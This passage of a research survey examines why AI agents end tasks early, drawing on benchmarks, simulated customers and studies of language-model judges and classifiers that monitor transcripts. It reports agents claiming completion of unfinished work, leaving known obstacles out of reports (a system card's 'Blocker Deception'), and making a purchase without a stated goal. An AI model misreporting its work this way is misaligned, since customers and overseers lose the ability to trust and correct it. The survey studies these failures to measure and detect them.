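Far more runs failed because the agent sent an unhelpful message than because it falsely claimed to be finished. Under the tag design, 1.6% of runs ended because the agent claimed completion too early, and 22.7% ended because of missing tags. Under the other design, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent sent a message when it needed to act, and the user had nothing to add.

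In a third design, the software checked the state of the task and sent the agent a message to continue if work remained. With this check alone, agents completed 40.8% of runs, no better than with the tag design. When the message also told the agent to use default values for anything it didn't know, completion rose to 81.1%. Many of the stalled agents had probably stopped to ask for a detail. A persistence instruction, which tells the agent to keep working until the whole request is resolved, would help such an agent only if the agent were also allowed to choose the detail itself.

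In τ²-bench's no-user mode, which has no simulated customer who could cause a failure, GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of the 114 telephone tasks and GPT-5.5 scored zero on 30. In one of these runs, the model declared the task done when the phone's measured speed was 27.5 Mbps, although the task required at least 200 Mbps. Some agents that scored zero may have had nothing left to try, so a zero does not necessarily mean that the agent stopped too early.

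In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), which asks coding agents to write whole software projects, two models often ended their runs in different ways. Qwen3-Thinking called the finish function within 100 turns on 49.0% of the 104 tasks, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. GPT-5 did so on only 13.4%, but on 84.5% it never called the function, which they attribute to an inability to proceed without a user. The 100-turn cutoff is a crude measure of premature termination, since an agent could in principle finish a small project correctly in fewer turns.

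### Losing track of the request

Models lose information over a conversation, as Laban and Hayashi (2025) showed in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving mathematics problems. They split each instruction into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Average performance fell by 39% compared with giving the full instruction at once. The split wording did not cause the drop, because models that received all the pieces in a single list reached 95% of their original performance.

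The models often wrote a complete answer before they had all the information, then relied on it too heavily when new pieces arrived. This resembles an agent treating the first part of a request as the whole. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the full instruction and 59.1% with one piece per turn. Repeating the information recovered only part of the difference. The score rose to 65.3% when each turn repeated all the earlier pieces, and to 76.6% when an extra final turn restated everything.

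However, Laban and Hayashi found no such drop in a translation task, where each turn added two sentences to a document. The models could translate the new sentences without revising the earlier ones. Many compound requests are more like this. Returning a water bottle doesn't change what the agent has to do about the address on another order, and the customer in the example states all three parts at the start. The 39% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent will drop the address. It may be more relevant to requests whose parts interact, such as Mei Davis's choice between a return and an exchange.

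Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than to a lack of ability. An agent that is asked to "fix my address" and corrects only the customer's profile could fail in this way without forgetting anything.

Long tasks give more direct evidence about stopping. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested five models on business tasks of increasing size, which they built by linking standard procedures together. Task size, measured as the amount of text that passes between a reference program and its tools, ranged from about 64,000 to one million tokens (the word fragments that models read). As tasks grew, the share of sub-goals that the models met fell from 90.4% to 46.8%.

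Agents also gave up early more often on larger tasks. The researchers looked at failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer. In 2.4% of these runs on the smallest tasks and 54.0% on the largest, the agent had met less than a quarter of the goals and used less than half of its permitted tool calls. Loss of context could contribute, since the software replaced older text with a summary once the input passed 200,000 tokens. But larger tasks also had more goals and more links between them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lost context from the difficulty of managing the work.

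An agent with good notes can stop early too. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents that help patients obtain care, for example by working out which insurance plan pays for a walker and ordering one. After every action, the software rebuilt a file of the facts, contacts, documents and results so far and put it in the agent's prompt. Agents still missed at least one required outcome in 53% of 1,974 runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash took 46 steps on average, against a limit of 150 actions, and missed an outcome in 62% of its runs, so many of those runs must have ended with actions to spare. The file did not list the required outcomes, so the agent had to work out what remained.

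### Remembering to act later

Prospective memory is the ability to carry out an intention later, at the right time, while doing something else. Someone who knows they need to post a letter but walks past the postbox has a lapse of prospective memory. An agent might have a similar problem if it can list all three parts of the water bottle request but closes the conversation after two.

Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, adapted a psychological test of this ability for language models. Over a simulated week of 80 steps, the model chooses an everyday activity at each step and also has to carry out any task that has come due. It might have to take asthma medication at 21:00, or book an appointment when a slot opens. Some cues appear only if the model checks a hidden source such as the clock or its email. The score is

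F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts tasks done when due, FP counts actions that were not due, and FN counts missed tasks. A model that tries every action at every step therefore scores badly.

Across eight models, the basic setup averaged 60.0%. Keeping a written to-do list raised the average to 62.8% and reduced wrong actions from 199 to 134. The best setup let the model turn on periodic reminders to check the hidden sources. It averaged 65.1%, and GPT-5.4 reached 79.1%. Forcing a reminder every 30 minutes lowered the average to 57.8% and produced 489 wrong actions.

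The week contains seven tasks that each model learns about on one day and must carry out on another. Across 56 attempts per setup, the eight models succeeded in 25 with the basic setup, 21 with the to-do list and 28 with the optional nudges. Writing down an intention did not make the models more likely to act on it days later, although the difference of four attempts between the basic setup and the to-do list could easily be chance.

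*TriggerBench* (2026) more directly separates remembering information from acting on it. With 100,000 tokens of context, models retrieved stored information almost perfectly when asked, but became much worse at acting on it unprompted. This is consistent with an agent that would answer correctly if the customer asked about the address but never mentions it otherwise.

StageIF provides some counterevidence. In one version, it told nine deployments to add a code only to their final reply, once the whole task was complete, and they did so in 99.0% of cases. The models can therefore carry an instruction through a short conversation and act on it at the end. Customer requests also differ from most tasks in PM-Bench because the agent can usually change an address as soon as it has permission, without waiting for a set time.

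### Following the situation instead of the request

A model may also act on its current situation and make little use of the request. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" in 400 situations from the middle of household, science and shopping tasks. They kept the history and current observation, and let the model ask a question instead of acting. GPT-5.6 Sol acted anyway in 81.3% of household responses, 36.7% of science responses and 94.6% of shopping responses.

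An agent acted most readily when the recent steps suggested an obvious next move. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time when they did, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or destination. In one shopping task, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that it had no stated goal, guessed from its own previous click that the customer wanted grey curtains, and bought them.

Buying is the last step of a shopping task, so it is the study's closest parallel to an early closing message. In customer service, a successful return could similarly cue the agent to close the conversation, because "Is there anything else I can help you with?" so often comes next. This is a conjecture, since the study did not test closing messages.

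Researchers tested how training affects models' use of the task description. They fine-tuned seven models on recorded runs, training each to predict the recorded responses. A model can predict the next action by checking what the task requires or by continuing a familiar sequence, and this training doesn't distinguish between the two. The researchers then replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, models repeated that action more often as training went on. Reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards instead of recorded responses, also increased the repetition in the one model they tried.

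Restating the task did not solve the problem. One model was trained to begin by repeating its instructions. It wrote that two cellphones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. The model had just written out the task, so forgetting can't explain the mistake.

As a remedy, the researchers added a penalty during training. For each recorded response, let L(original) be the model's average prediction error given the correct task, and L(swapped) the error given a similar but different task. Their ratio is

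ρ = L(swapped) / L(original)

A higher ratio means that the response depends more on the task description. If ρ₀ is the ratio before training, the penalty is proportional to

max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

so it applies only when the response has become less dependent on the task. For Qwen3-8B, average success on unfamiliar types of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. This supports the idea that neglect of the task description causes some failures, although the researchers did not report how many of those failures were early stops.

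The broader claim that chats with one request per message teach models to stop after one part is harder to assess. A good test would train two copies of a model on conversations that differ only in the number of requests per message, then compare how often each copy leaves part of a request undone. None of the experiments described here does this. The behavior of the research agent that stopped after the first of six stages is consistent with the claim, but a loop that returns control after any message would produce the same result.

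### Evidence from inside the models

Most of this evidence is behavioural. *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, *PM-Bench*, *TriggerBench* and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* infer causes only from what models write and do. The main exception is the work on task insensitivity, which also measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier piece of text. During fine-tuning, attention from response tokens to the task description fell overall, while attention to the current observation rose. Attention to the task description fell in most of the model's attention components in 20 of 21 combinations of model and environment. Attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses, because later parts of the text can carry the same information, so Liu and colleagues also ran the experiments with swapped tasks.

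Other researchers have looked for a record of progress inside the model. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to estimate how far the model had got through a stretch of reasoning. The probes worked, though less well on long stretches. They detected position in a text, which is different from tracking which orders have been corrected and which haven't.

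*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on moving through a grid, picking up a key and opening a door. Before the model began its reasoning, probes detected with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open, even in situations that were not in the probes' training data. After the reasoning, accuracy was about 89%. The model still made many poor moves. In three examples, it correctly answered that a wall blocked its chosen direction and walked into it anyway.

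*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports a similar gap in its behavioural results, where agents kept searching a source after judging its results useless. Telling them about a step limit made them stop near the limit, and telling them that they could answer without evidence made them stop indiscriminately. Most of these tests used small models, and the agents failed by continuing for too long. But the results show that an agent's own assessment of its situation may have little influence on when it stops.

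None of these studies examined a model's activations as it wrote a premature closing message. Researchers could train a probe to detect whether the address is still wrong and apply it to those activations. If the probe detected the unfinished change, the problem would probably lie in how the model turns information into action. If it didn't, poor tracking or loss of the request would be more likely.

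## Closing messages that report unfinished work as done

The simulated customer in the shop can't check whether a closing message such as "your return has been processed, you're all set" is true, so a false or incomplete one can lead it to write the stop token. The message also stays in the transcript, where it may lead a support manager, or a language model that screens conversations for mistakes, to judge that the agent did everything the customer asked for.

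A closing message can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the agent in the water bottle example has processed the return but forgotten to change the address. It writes, "Your return has been processed, and $54.04 will go back to your card. Is there anything else I can help you with?" Both details about the return are correct. But the customer asked for the address change in the first message, and people normally expect someone reporting on a job to mention any part they haven't done. A customer who doesn't think to ask about the address will leave without learning that it wasn't changed.

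### Sorting failures by their last message

Advani looked for false success in 9,876 τ²-bench runs from the public leaderboard. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and they failed in 1,730 runs. For each failed run, a program searched the agent's last message for completion phrases, such as "successfully", "has been", "refund of $" and "you're all set", and for admissions, such as "I cannot", "unable to process", "shall I proceed" and announcements of a transfer to a human.

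- If the message contains a completion phrase and no admission, the run is a false success.
- If it contains an admission and no completion phrase, the run is an honest failure.
- If it contains both or neither, the run is ambiguous.

The program found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs. The mix varied a great deal between the three businesses:

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
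|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telephone | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The percentages are shares of failures. False success occurred in about 10% of all runs in both the airline and the shop.

To check the program's labels, human annotators classified 100 runs it had labelled as false successes and 100 it had labelled as honest failures, before seeing those labels. Their classifications matched the program's on 91.5% of the runs. In 11 of the 17 disagreements, the annotator considered the run ambiguous because the message mixed claims with hedges. GPT-5, given the same runs and definitions, matched the human classifications on only 83.5%, less often than the program, which uses a list of phrases.

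The check left out the ambiguous runs, some of which may also be false successes. If all of them were, the shares would rise to 62% for the airline, 71% for the shop and 21% for the telephone company. Even then, the telephone company's share would be less than half the lowest estimate for the airline or the shop.

### What the phrases pick up

The program does not compare the agent's message with its tool calls. The table below applies the program's phrases to five ways the agent might end the water bottle example after returning the bottle but not changing the address.

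| Last message | Is it accurate? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Your return has been processed, and $54.04 will go back to your card." | Yes, but it leaves out the address | False success |
| "Your return has been processed and your address has been updated." | No | False success |
| "You're welcome, have a great day!" | It makes no claim | Ambiguous |
| "The return is done. Shall I proceed with the address change?" | Yes | Ambiguous |
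| "I cannot change the address on a pending order." | No, the agent has a tool for this | Honest failure |

An accurate message about the return gets the same label as an invented address change. The agent that says what remains gets the label "ambiguous", because "is done" and "shall I proceed" come from different sets of phrases. An agent that wrongly denies being able to help counts as honest. A failed run that ends with "it has been a pleasure" would count as a false success, because "has been" is on the list. The human check suggests that such cases are fairly rare, though an annotator could easily have accepted the label for the accurate message about the return.

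All five endings would be premature if the conversation stopped there, but only two count as false success. Mei Patel's agent left the wrong address on one of her two orders and ended by wishing her a great day, which would probably count as ambiguous.

The label also covers wrong actions that the agent reports as successful, such as a refund to the wrong card. Advani does not separate these cases from those where the agent dropped a sub-task, so the 47% figure for the shop is not an estimate of how often agents stop too soon.

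### Customers who can check the result

Only 15 of the 442 failures on the telephone tasks were false successes, possibly because the simulated customer in these tasks can read the phone's status bar and contradict a false claim. Advani offers this as a hypothesis, because only one of the three τ²-bench domains in the study has such a customer, and that domain differs from the shop and the airline in other ways too. For example, its tasks are repairs, and an agent that runs out of repairs to try has an obvious reason to transfer the customer.

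If the explanation is right, the customers probably correct false claims more than they deter them. GPT-4.1 sometimes claimed completion too soon in the progress-tag experiment, which also used the telephone tasks. When the customer answers that there is still no signal, the agent carries on, so its false claim is no longer the last message. A shop customer who could open the order page might have the same effect, but this comparison can't confirm it.

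### Differences between models

False success made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The two Claude models were at about 30–35%, and the Gemini models and GLM-5 were at about 40–50%. These shares depend partly on which tasks each model failed. A model that failed mostly on telephone tasks would have a low share even if it made as many false claims on shop tasks as any other model.

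Advani read the reasoning that Qwen3-Max-Thinking wrote before its replies in the false successes. It explained why the action should have worked, without any check of the database, and then moved on to telling the customer. Phrases such as "successfully" and "inform the customer" were typical. The reasoning averaged 1,274 characters in these runs, compared with 486 for other models.

That comparison doesn't include Qwen3-Max-Thinking's successful runs, so it can't show whether the model reasons differently when it is wrong. One model is also weak evidence about reasoning in general. The example does show that an agent can write a long argument about whether it has finished and never look anything up.

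### Agents that record their own verdict

AppWorld agents record success or failure themselves, so their runs provide a measure of false success that doesn't depend on the wording of their closing messages. The available runs come from older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder). Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because their agents never recorded a failure, regardless of the outcome.

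With the other two designs, agents recorded a verdict on 1,879 failed runs, and marked 1,425 of them (75.8%) as "success". The share ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. The agents recorded "success" 2,014 times in all, so about 71% of their success reports were false. Current models would probably do better, but for these agents a recorded success was weak evidence that the work was done.

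Many of the false reports followed runs in which the agent had only looked things up. For example, it might request a list of payments several times, change nothing, and record "success". Agents falsely reported success in 94.5% of failed Spotify tasks, the highest share, and in 65.2% of failed Amazon tasks, the lowest. Amazon tasks require the agent to place an order or make a payment.

Only some of these runs look like premature termination. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely recorded success had made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, the agents that falsely recorded success had made more calls, averaging 51 compared with 34. An agent that reports success after 51 calls may have run out of ideas rather than stopped after the first part of the task.

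### Why language-model judges miss these cases

A common way to monitor agents is to have another language model read each transcript and judge whether the task was completed. Advani tested five such judges on about 300 τ²-bench runs, divided roughly equally among false successes, honest failures and genuine successes. Each judge answered whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence c between 0 and 1. The suspicion score s is then

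s = 1 − c if the judge answers "completed", and s = c if it answers "not completed"

A judge that answers "completed" with confidence 0.9 therefore gives a suspicion score of 0.1.

The measure of success is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counting half:

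AUROC = P(s_false > s_genuine) + ½ P(s_false = s_genuine)

A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

The highest score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading transcripts without the agent's closing message. With the closing message included, the same judge scored 0.576. Neither a checklist of things to verify nor an instruction to go through the conversation turn by turn made much difference. Three judges were also given the full specification, which lists the actions a correct agent would take. In the water bottle example, a judge could have looked for the address change on that list and then checked the tool calls for it. The best score with the specification was only 0.632.

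Judges take confident language as evidence of completion, according to the study. The most direct support comes from a small test in which GPT-4o rewrote the last messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success and left the tool calls unchanged. For example, an apology that a refund needed manual approval became an announcement that the refund had gone through. Among the 45 runs with explicit admissions of failure, the change in wording alone led GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, to each change their verdict on 11, or about a quarter.

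The closing message's confident wording can't be the only problem, though. Removing the message raised the score for four of the five judges, but usually by only a few hundredths. With about 100 runs in each group, differences that small could be due to chance. Without the message, the judges still did little better than guessing. Perhaps they had trouble matching a long series of tool calls to the request, or earlier messages misled them in the same way.

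Some of the other evidence is less convincing because it comes from comparing only failed runs. The judges gave honest failures much higher suspicion scores than false successes, which Advani treats as a sign that they ranked the runs backwards. But a perfect judge would call both kinds failures with equal confidence, so its AUROC for telling them apart would be 0.5. The AppWorld test of judges has the same flaw, so its best score of 0.537 doesn't show that judges overlook failures there.

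All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may also understate what the newest models can do.

### Why counting words works better

A much simpler program did better on τ²-bench. It counts the words and two-word phrases in a transcript and gives more weight to those that are frequent there but rare in other transcripts, a method called TF-IDF. A classifier learns from labelled runs how strongly each term indicates false success, then adds up the evidence in a new run.

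On tasks outside its training data, this approach reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the type of classifier. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better, at 0.83. The word-counting program takes about a millisecond per transcript, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

The classifier has an advantage that the judges lacked, since it learned from thousands of labelled runs in the same three businesses. It doesn't have to understand the request. It only needs patterns that tend to accompany failure, and some of those patterns come from the way the study was set up:

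- Every false success contains a completion phrase by definition, while a genuine success may end with a simple goodbye. "Has been" and "successfully" are the classifier's two most important terms.
- The telephone tasks account for 44% of the genuine successes and only 2% of the false ones. A program that did nothing except recognise telephone conversations would reach an AUROC of about 0.71.

Advani tested whether the classifier relies on completion phrases in two separate ways. Removing the 30 most important terms lowered the score by 0.001, and leaving out the closing message still gave 0.924. The classifier scores at this level when its training data includes other runs of the same tasks, so it could have learned which tasks agents usually fail. The tests therefore don't show how much it relies on completion phrases when a task is new. The imbalance between businesses is probably not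 the whole explanation either, because the classifier scored 0.834 on the runs used to test the judges, which were spread more evenly across businesses.

The patterns carry over poorly to a new business. Classifiers trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. With 100 labelled examples of each class from the new business, the simplest classifier got back to 0.83.

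### How many false successes a reviewer would find

A company could use the classifier to choose which conversations a person should review. When it flags the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it identifies 72% of all false successes (its recall), and 50% of the conversations it flags are false successes (its precision). If 70 out of 1,000 conversations are false successes, a reviewer would read the 100 flagged conversations, find about 50 false successes and miss about 20.

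The best judge had a recall of 13% and a precision of 58% at the same flag rate. Its precision looks better than the classifier's, but the two sets of figures come from different mixtures of runs. The share of false successes in a sample follows from the other three numbers:

share = precision × flag rate / recall

By this calculation, about 7% of the runs in the classifier's sample are false successes, compared with 45% in the judge's. High precision is much easier to achieve when nearly half the runs are false successes. If the judge made errors at the same rates in a sample with 7% false successes, its precision would be about 11%.

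The classifier's figures are probably too optimistic for new tasks. Together with its results at other flag rates, they imply an AUROC of about 0.9, which is closer to its score on familiar tasks (0.94) than on unseen ones (0.83). Advani recommends using the classifier only to select runs for human review, and suggests comparing the agent's claims directly with the database where mistakes would be serious. Completion checks apply the same idea and can keep the agent from stopping.

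### Obstacles missing from GPT-6.2's reports

A report can also mislead by leaving out why the agent didn't do part of the work. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. But they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work," according to the system card's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", where a blocker is something that prevents work from continuing.

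In the water bottle example, the tool for changing addresses might fail with an error. An agent with this habit would report the return and the refund but leave out the error. Every sentence in the message could be true, yet the customer wouldn't know that the agent had tried to change the address and failed. The omission matters even if the agent was right to stop, because a customer who knows about the error can phone the shop before the parcel leaves.

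An agent that fails to report an obstacle has already encountered it, so this omission may be easier to correct with a prompt than a forgotten sub-task.

Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, collected reactions from people with early access to the models. Some found that the models abandoned assignments prematurely, got stuck in unproductive loops and wrote summaries that were hard to understand. These are anecdotes, and some may concern an earlier version. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that the company had made substantial changes in the three to four days before the launch, which some reviewers had probably missed.

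## Simulated users that end the conversation too early

In τ-bench and its successors, the simulated customer decides when the conversation ends, so an agent can do everything right and still score zero. If the customer in the water bottle example agrees to the address change and ends the conversation in the same message, the agent never gets a turn to call the tool. After this early user stop, the database is the same as if the agent had forgotten to change the address.

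### How a simulated customer decides to stop

The simulator's hidden instructions describe the customer and what the customer wants, and give general rules for playing the part. Under the original τ-bench rules, once its goal is satisfied, the simulator ends the conversation by sending ###STOP### "as a standalone message without anything else", and nobody checks its decision to stop.

The simulator has to judge from the agent's messages alone whether its goal is satisfied, but it can still catch some omissions. For example, if the agent's closing message mentions only the return, the simulator can compare that message with its instructions, which also list the address.

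### "Yes" and goodbye in one message

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) gives an example from a shop. A customer named Yusuf wants to change the delivery address on a pending order and switch his Bluetooth speaker to the cheapest green version.

1. The agent describes both changes and asks him to reply YES to approve them.
2. He writes "yes".
3. The agent changes the address and reports it. It then gives the details of the speaker swap and asks whether he wants it.
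4. He writes "yes ###STOP###".

The episode ends one tool call short of success, with the old speaker still on the order. The agent had chosen the right sequence, which was to change the address before swapping the speaker. In another printed example with the same order, the agent swapped the speaker first and could no longer change the address.

Kantharuban and Mueller blame the simulator, which seems right, but the agent is partly at fault too. After asking for and getting approval for both changes, it asked again about the speaker. Perhaps its first message lacked the detail needed for the yes to count under the shop's policy. If the message was detailed enough, acting on the first yes would have finished the job.

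*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows a simulated customer booking a flight from Dallas to Newark. The agent lists the details and asks for confirmation. The customer tells it to go ahead but includes the stop token in the same message, which ends the conversation before the agent can book the flight. This simulator builds on the one from τ-bench, whose original rule was to send the stop token as a standalone message. A simulator that followed that rule would have said yes, waited for the agent's answer and only then sent the token.

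Early stops of this kind hurt careful agents most. The policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before any change, and each time the agent asks, the simulator may agree and end the conversation before the agent can act. An agent that breaks the policy by acting without asking avoids this risk and can still earn the full reward.

The software also contributes to the problem. A person who types "yes" and closes the window has still given permission, and a real shop's system could make the change afterwards. In the test, the token ends the conversation before the agent can make the change. Giving the agent one more turn after the token would probably solve this particular problem.

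Some simulators also end the conversation when they get stuck. Kantharuban and Mueller compared several simulators on one task, in which a customer wants to exchange wireless earbuds. One simulator gave an order number that didn't exist. When the agent asked it to check, it replied that it had no other number and added the stop token. Another gave an invalid item number and stopped when the agent asked for a valid one. Both conversations ended before the agent had a fair chance to do anything.

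### How often simulators spoil a conversation

No available study gives a rate for early stops that excludes both other errors and doubtful judgements. The closest figures come from three different ways of counting.

In the τ²-bench conversations that Barres and colleagues checked, simulator errors serious enough to block the task were least common on telecom tasks, at 6%, compared with 12–13% on retail and airline tasks. These figures cover all such errors, including early stops, invented details and ignored instructions. On telecom tasks, the simulator can read the phone's status bar, which probably helps it avoid errors.

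Kantharuban and Mueller examined failed conversations to determine who was to blame. They used 483 conversations from an earlier study in which people played the customer in shop and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They ran the same tasks with simulated customers and had a language model attribute each failure to the agent, the customer or the test software. A researcher reviewed the labels in three batches of 100 and changed only one in the last batch. This agreement may overstate the labels' accuracy, since the researcher saw the model's label before deciding.

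The table shows the results for people and for two simulators without an added personality. The last column is the failure rate multiplied by the customer's share of failures, so it is only a rough estimate.

| Who plays the customer | Agent's success rate | Failures due to the customer | Conversations the customer spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 21% | about 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 70% | 29% | about 9% |
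| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 35% | about 21% |

A third plain simulator, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, caused only 9% of the failures in its conversations. "Due to the customer" covers early stops, customers who stray from the task or claim to be someone else, and other mistakes such as asking for the wrong item. Kantharuban and Mueller don't report these separately, so the last column is at best a rough upper limit on early stops.

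*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts premature termination by the simulator separately. A language model checked shop conversations for 12 possible simulator errors. With the standard τ²-bench simulator, it found premature termination in 8.4% of conversations and an incomplete goal, where the simulator fails to pursue everything in its instructions, in 18.5%. The simulators were open models, mostly smaller than the ones companies use for published scores. The 8.4% includes early stops after the agent had already made a fatal mistake, so not all of them changed the result.

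An early-stop rate of a few percent seems plausible for a good simulator. This is small compared with the failure rate of a 2024 agent, but it could account for a large share of the failures of an agent that succeeds in 85–90% of runs.

### Two effects of "Is there anything else?"

After finishing one part of a request, an agent often asks whether the customer needs anything else. The effect of this question depends on how much the customer has already said.

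If the customer has so far mentioned only the water bottle, the agent needs the question to find out about the address.

If the customer stated everything at the start, the agent learns nothing new by asking the question, but the simulator gets a chance to notice what the agent missed. The simulator may answer "yes, you still need to fix the address", and the agent then completes the task as if it had never forgotten. Or the simulator may answer "no, that's all, thanks" and leave, as Mei Patel did while her second parcel still had the wrong address.

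In the second situation, a forgetful agent can send the same closing message and succeed or fail depending on the simulator. If the simulator reminds the agent, the final score doesn't show the omission.

### Reminders and early stops in numbers

Suppose an agent drops part of the request in 20% of runs. The simulator reminds it in 60% of those runs, and the agent then always finishes the job. The simulator also stops too early in 5% of all runs, whatever the agent has done. These numbers are invented but plausible.

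The agent's uncorrected omissions affect

0.20 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.08

or 8% of runs. A run succeeds only if it has neither an uncorrected omission nor an early stop, so the measured failure rate is

1 − (1 − 0.08) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.126

or 12.6%. In 1,000 runs, the agent would drop something in 200. Reminders would rescue 120 of these, leaving 80. Early stops would occur in 50 runs, of which about four would already have failed because of an omission. The other 46 would be failures that the simulator caused alone. The total is 126.

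The rate at which the agent forgets things is 20%, not 12.6% or 8%. Someone who reads the failed transcripts and discards the early stops will get close to 8%. To find the 20%, they would also have to look for reminders in the successful transcripts.

The next table adds a second agent, which drops a part in only 10% of runs, and varies how often the simulator gives reminders. Early stops stay at 5%.

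| Reminders after an omission | Failures, agent that drops 20% | Failures, agent that drops 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24.0% | 14.5% |
| 60% of the time | 12.6% | 8.8% |
| Always | 5.0% | 5.0% |

One agent is twice as forgetful as the other. The gap between them is 9.5 percentage points with a simulated customer that never gives reminders, and it disappears with one that always does. A very attentive simulated customer is therefore a poor way to measure premature termination by the agent.

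The reminder rate also depends on the agent's honesty. If the agent falsely reports that it has done everything, the simulator has no reason to object and almost never reminds it. If an honest agent and a dishonest one each dropped a part in 20% of runs, the honest one would fail in 12.6% of all runs and the dishonest one in 24%. Part of the harm from false reports of success therefore appears as a lower score in tests with a simulated customer.

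Early stops lower pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all k attempts at a task, more than they lower pass^1. If a simulator stops early in 5% of runs, at random and equally on all tasks, a perfect agent's pass^1 is 95%, but its pass^8 is 0.95^8, or about 66%. A reader could easily conclude from the lower score that the agent is unreliable.

The calculation assumes that early stops don't depend on the agent's behaviour, but the example of Yusuf's speaker contradicts this. An agent that asks for confirmation more often will probably have more of its conversations end early.

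### Stricter rules for stopping

The easiest fix is to rewrite the simulator's instructions. Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) do this in *ττ-Bench*, a benchmark in which coding agents build customer-service agents that then face simulated customers. The simulator may stop only after the agent has confirmed that every action the scenario requires is complete. The instructions state that agreeing to an action does not complete it and that "the agent still needs a turn to act on it." If the customer only wants information, the simulator must wait until the agent has provided all of it.

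*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule in its τ²-bench experiments, which evaluate software that blocks an agent's forbidden actions. Under this rule, the task is complete only when the agent has reported the actual outcome, which may be "success, failure, or transfer". The simulator must never put a stop token in a message that authorises an action or asks a question. If the agent promises to do something, the simulator must wait until the agent reports having done it.

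The mention of failure improves on the rule in *ττ-Bench*, because the correct outcome is sometimes a refusal, as when a customer wants to change an order that has already shipped. A simulator that took the *ττ-Bench* rule literally would wait for a confirmation that never comes, so a rule meant to prevent early stopping can keep the simulated customer from stopping at all.

Both rules directly address the case of Yusuf's speaker and probably help, but neither team measured by how much. Palumbo and colleagues used the new instructions both with and without the blocking software to reduce random variation in the results, so they have no run with the old rule for comparison.

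### A second model that checks the ending

Instructions work only if the simulator follows them. Shim and colleagues added checks outside the simulator. One language model lists the pieces of information in the customer's instructions and ticks off each one as the customer mentions it. If the simulator tries to leave with pieces unmentioned, another component adds them to its message. A separate "ending verifier" checks any later attempt to leave. If the agent still has to act or is waiting for an answer, the verifier deletes the stop token and the conversation continues. In the flight example, the customer's message would become a plain "yes", and the agent could then book the flight.

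The researchers compared their complete simulator with one that relies on its prompt, but they did not test the verifier alone. The comparison used 89 travel-booking tasks from MultiWOZ, an older collection of customer conversations, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent and an ordinary cooperative customer. The agent succeeded in 92.7% of runs with the extra checks and 93.5% without them. With 356 runs per simulator, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. These tasks also left little room for improvement, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit on harder ones.

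The list of information seems to work. A checking program flagged only 37 of 1,230 conversations for leaving something out, and it was wrong about 18 of them. In ten more, the customer had a good reason for the omission, such as not needing to mention a backup plan after getting their first choice. The other nine lacked only background remarks, such as an interest in gaming. At least for this simulator, the customer almost always mentions everything that matters, so the remaining risk is in when the customer leaves.

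### An explicit agenda

ARGUS, the simulator from Zheng and colleagues, splits each of the customer's turns into two steps. Before the conversation, a language model turns the hidden instructions into a stack of goals, with the current one on top. On each turn, the simulator first updates the stack using four operations:

- PUSH adds a new need on top, such as answering a question from the agent.
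- POP removes the top goal once the conversation has dealt with it.
- MODIFY changes a goal, for example when a condition in the instructions comes true.
- WAIT leaves the stack alone.

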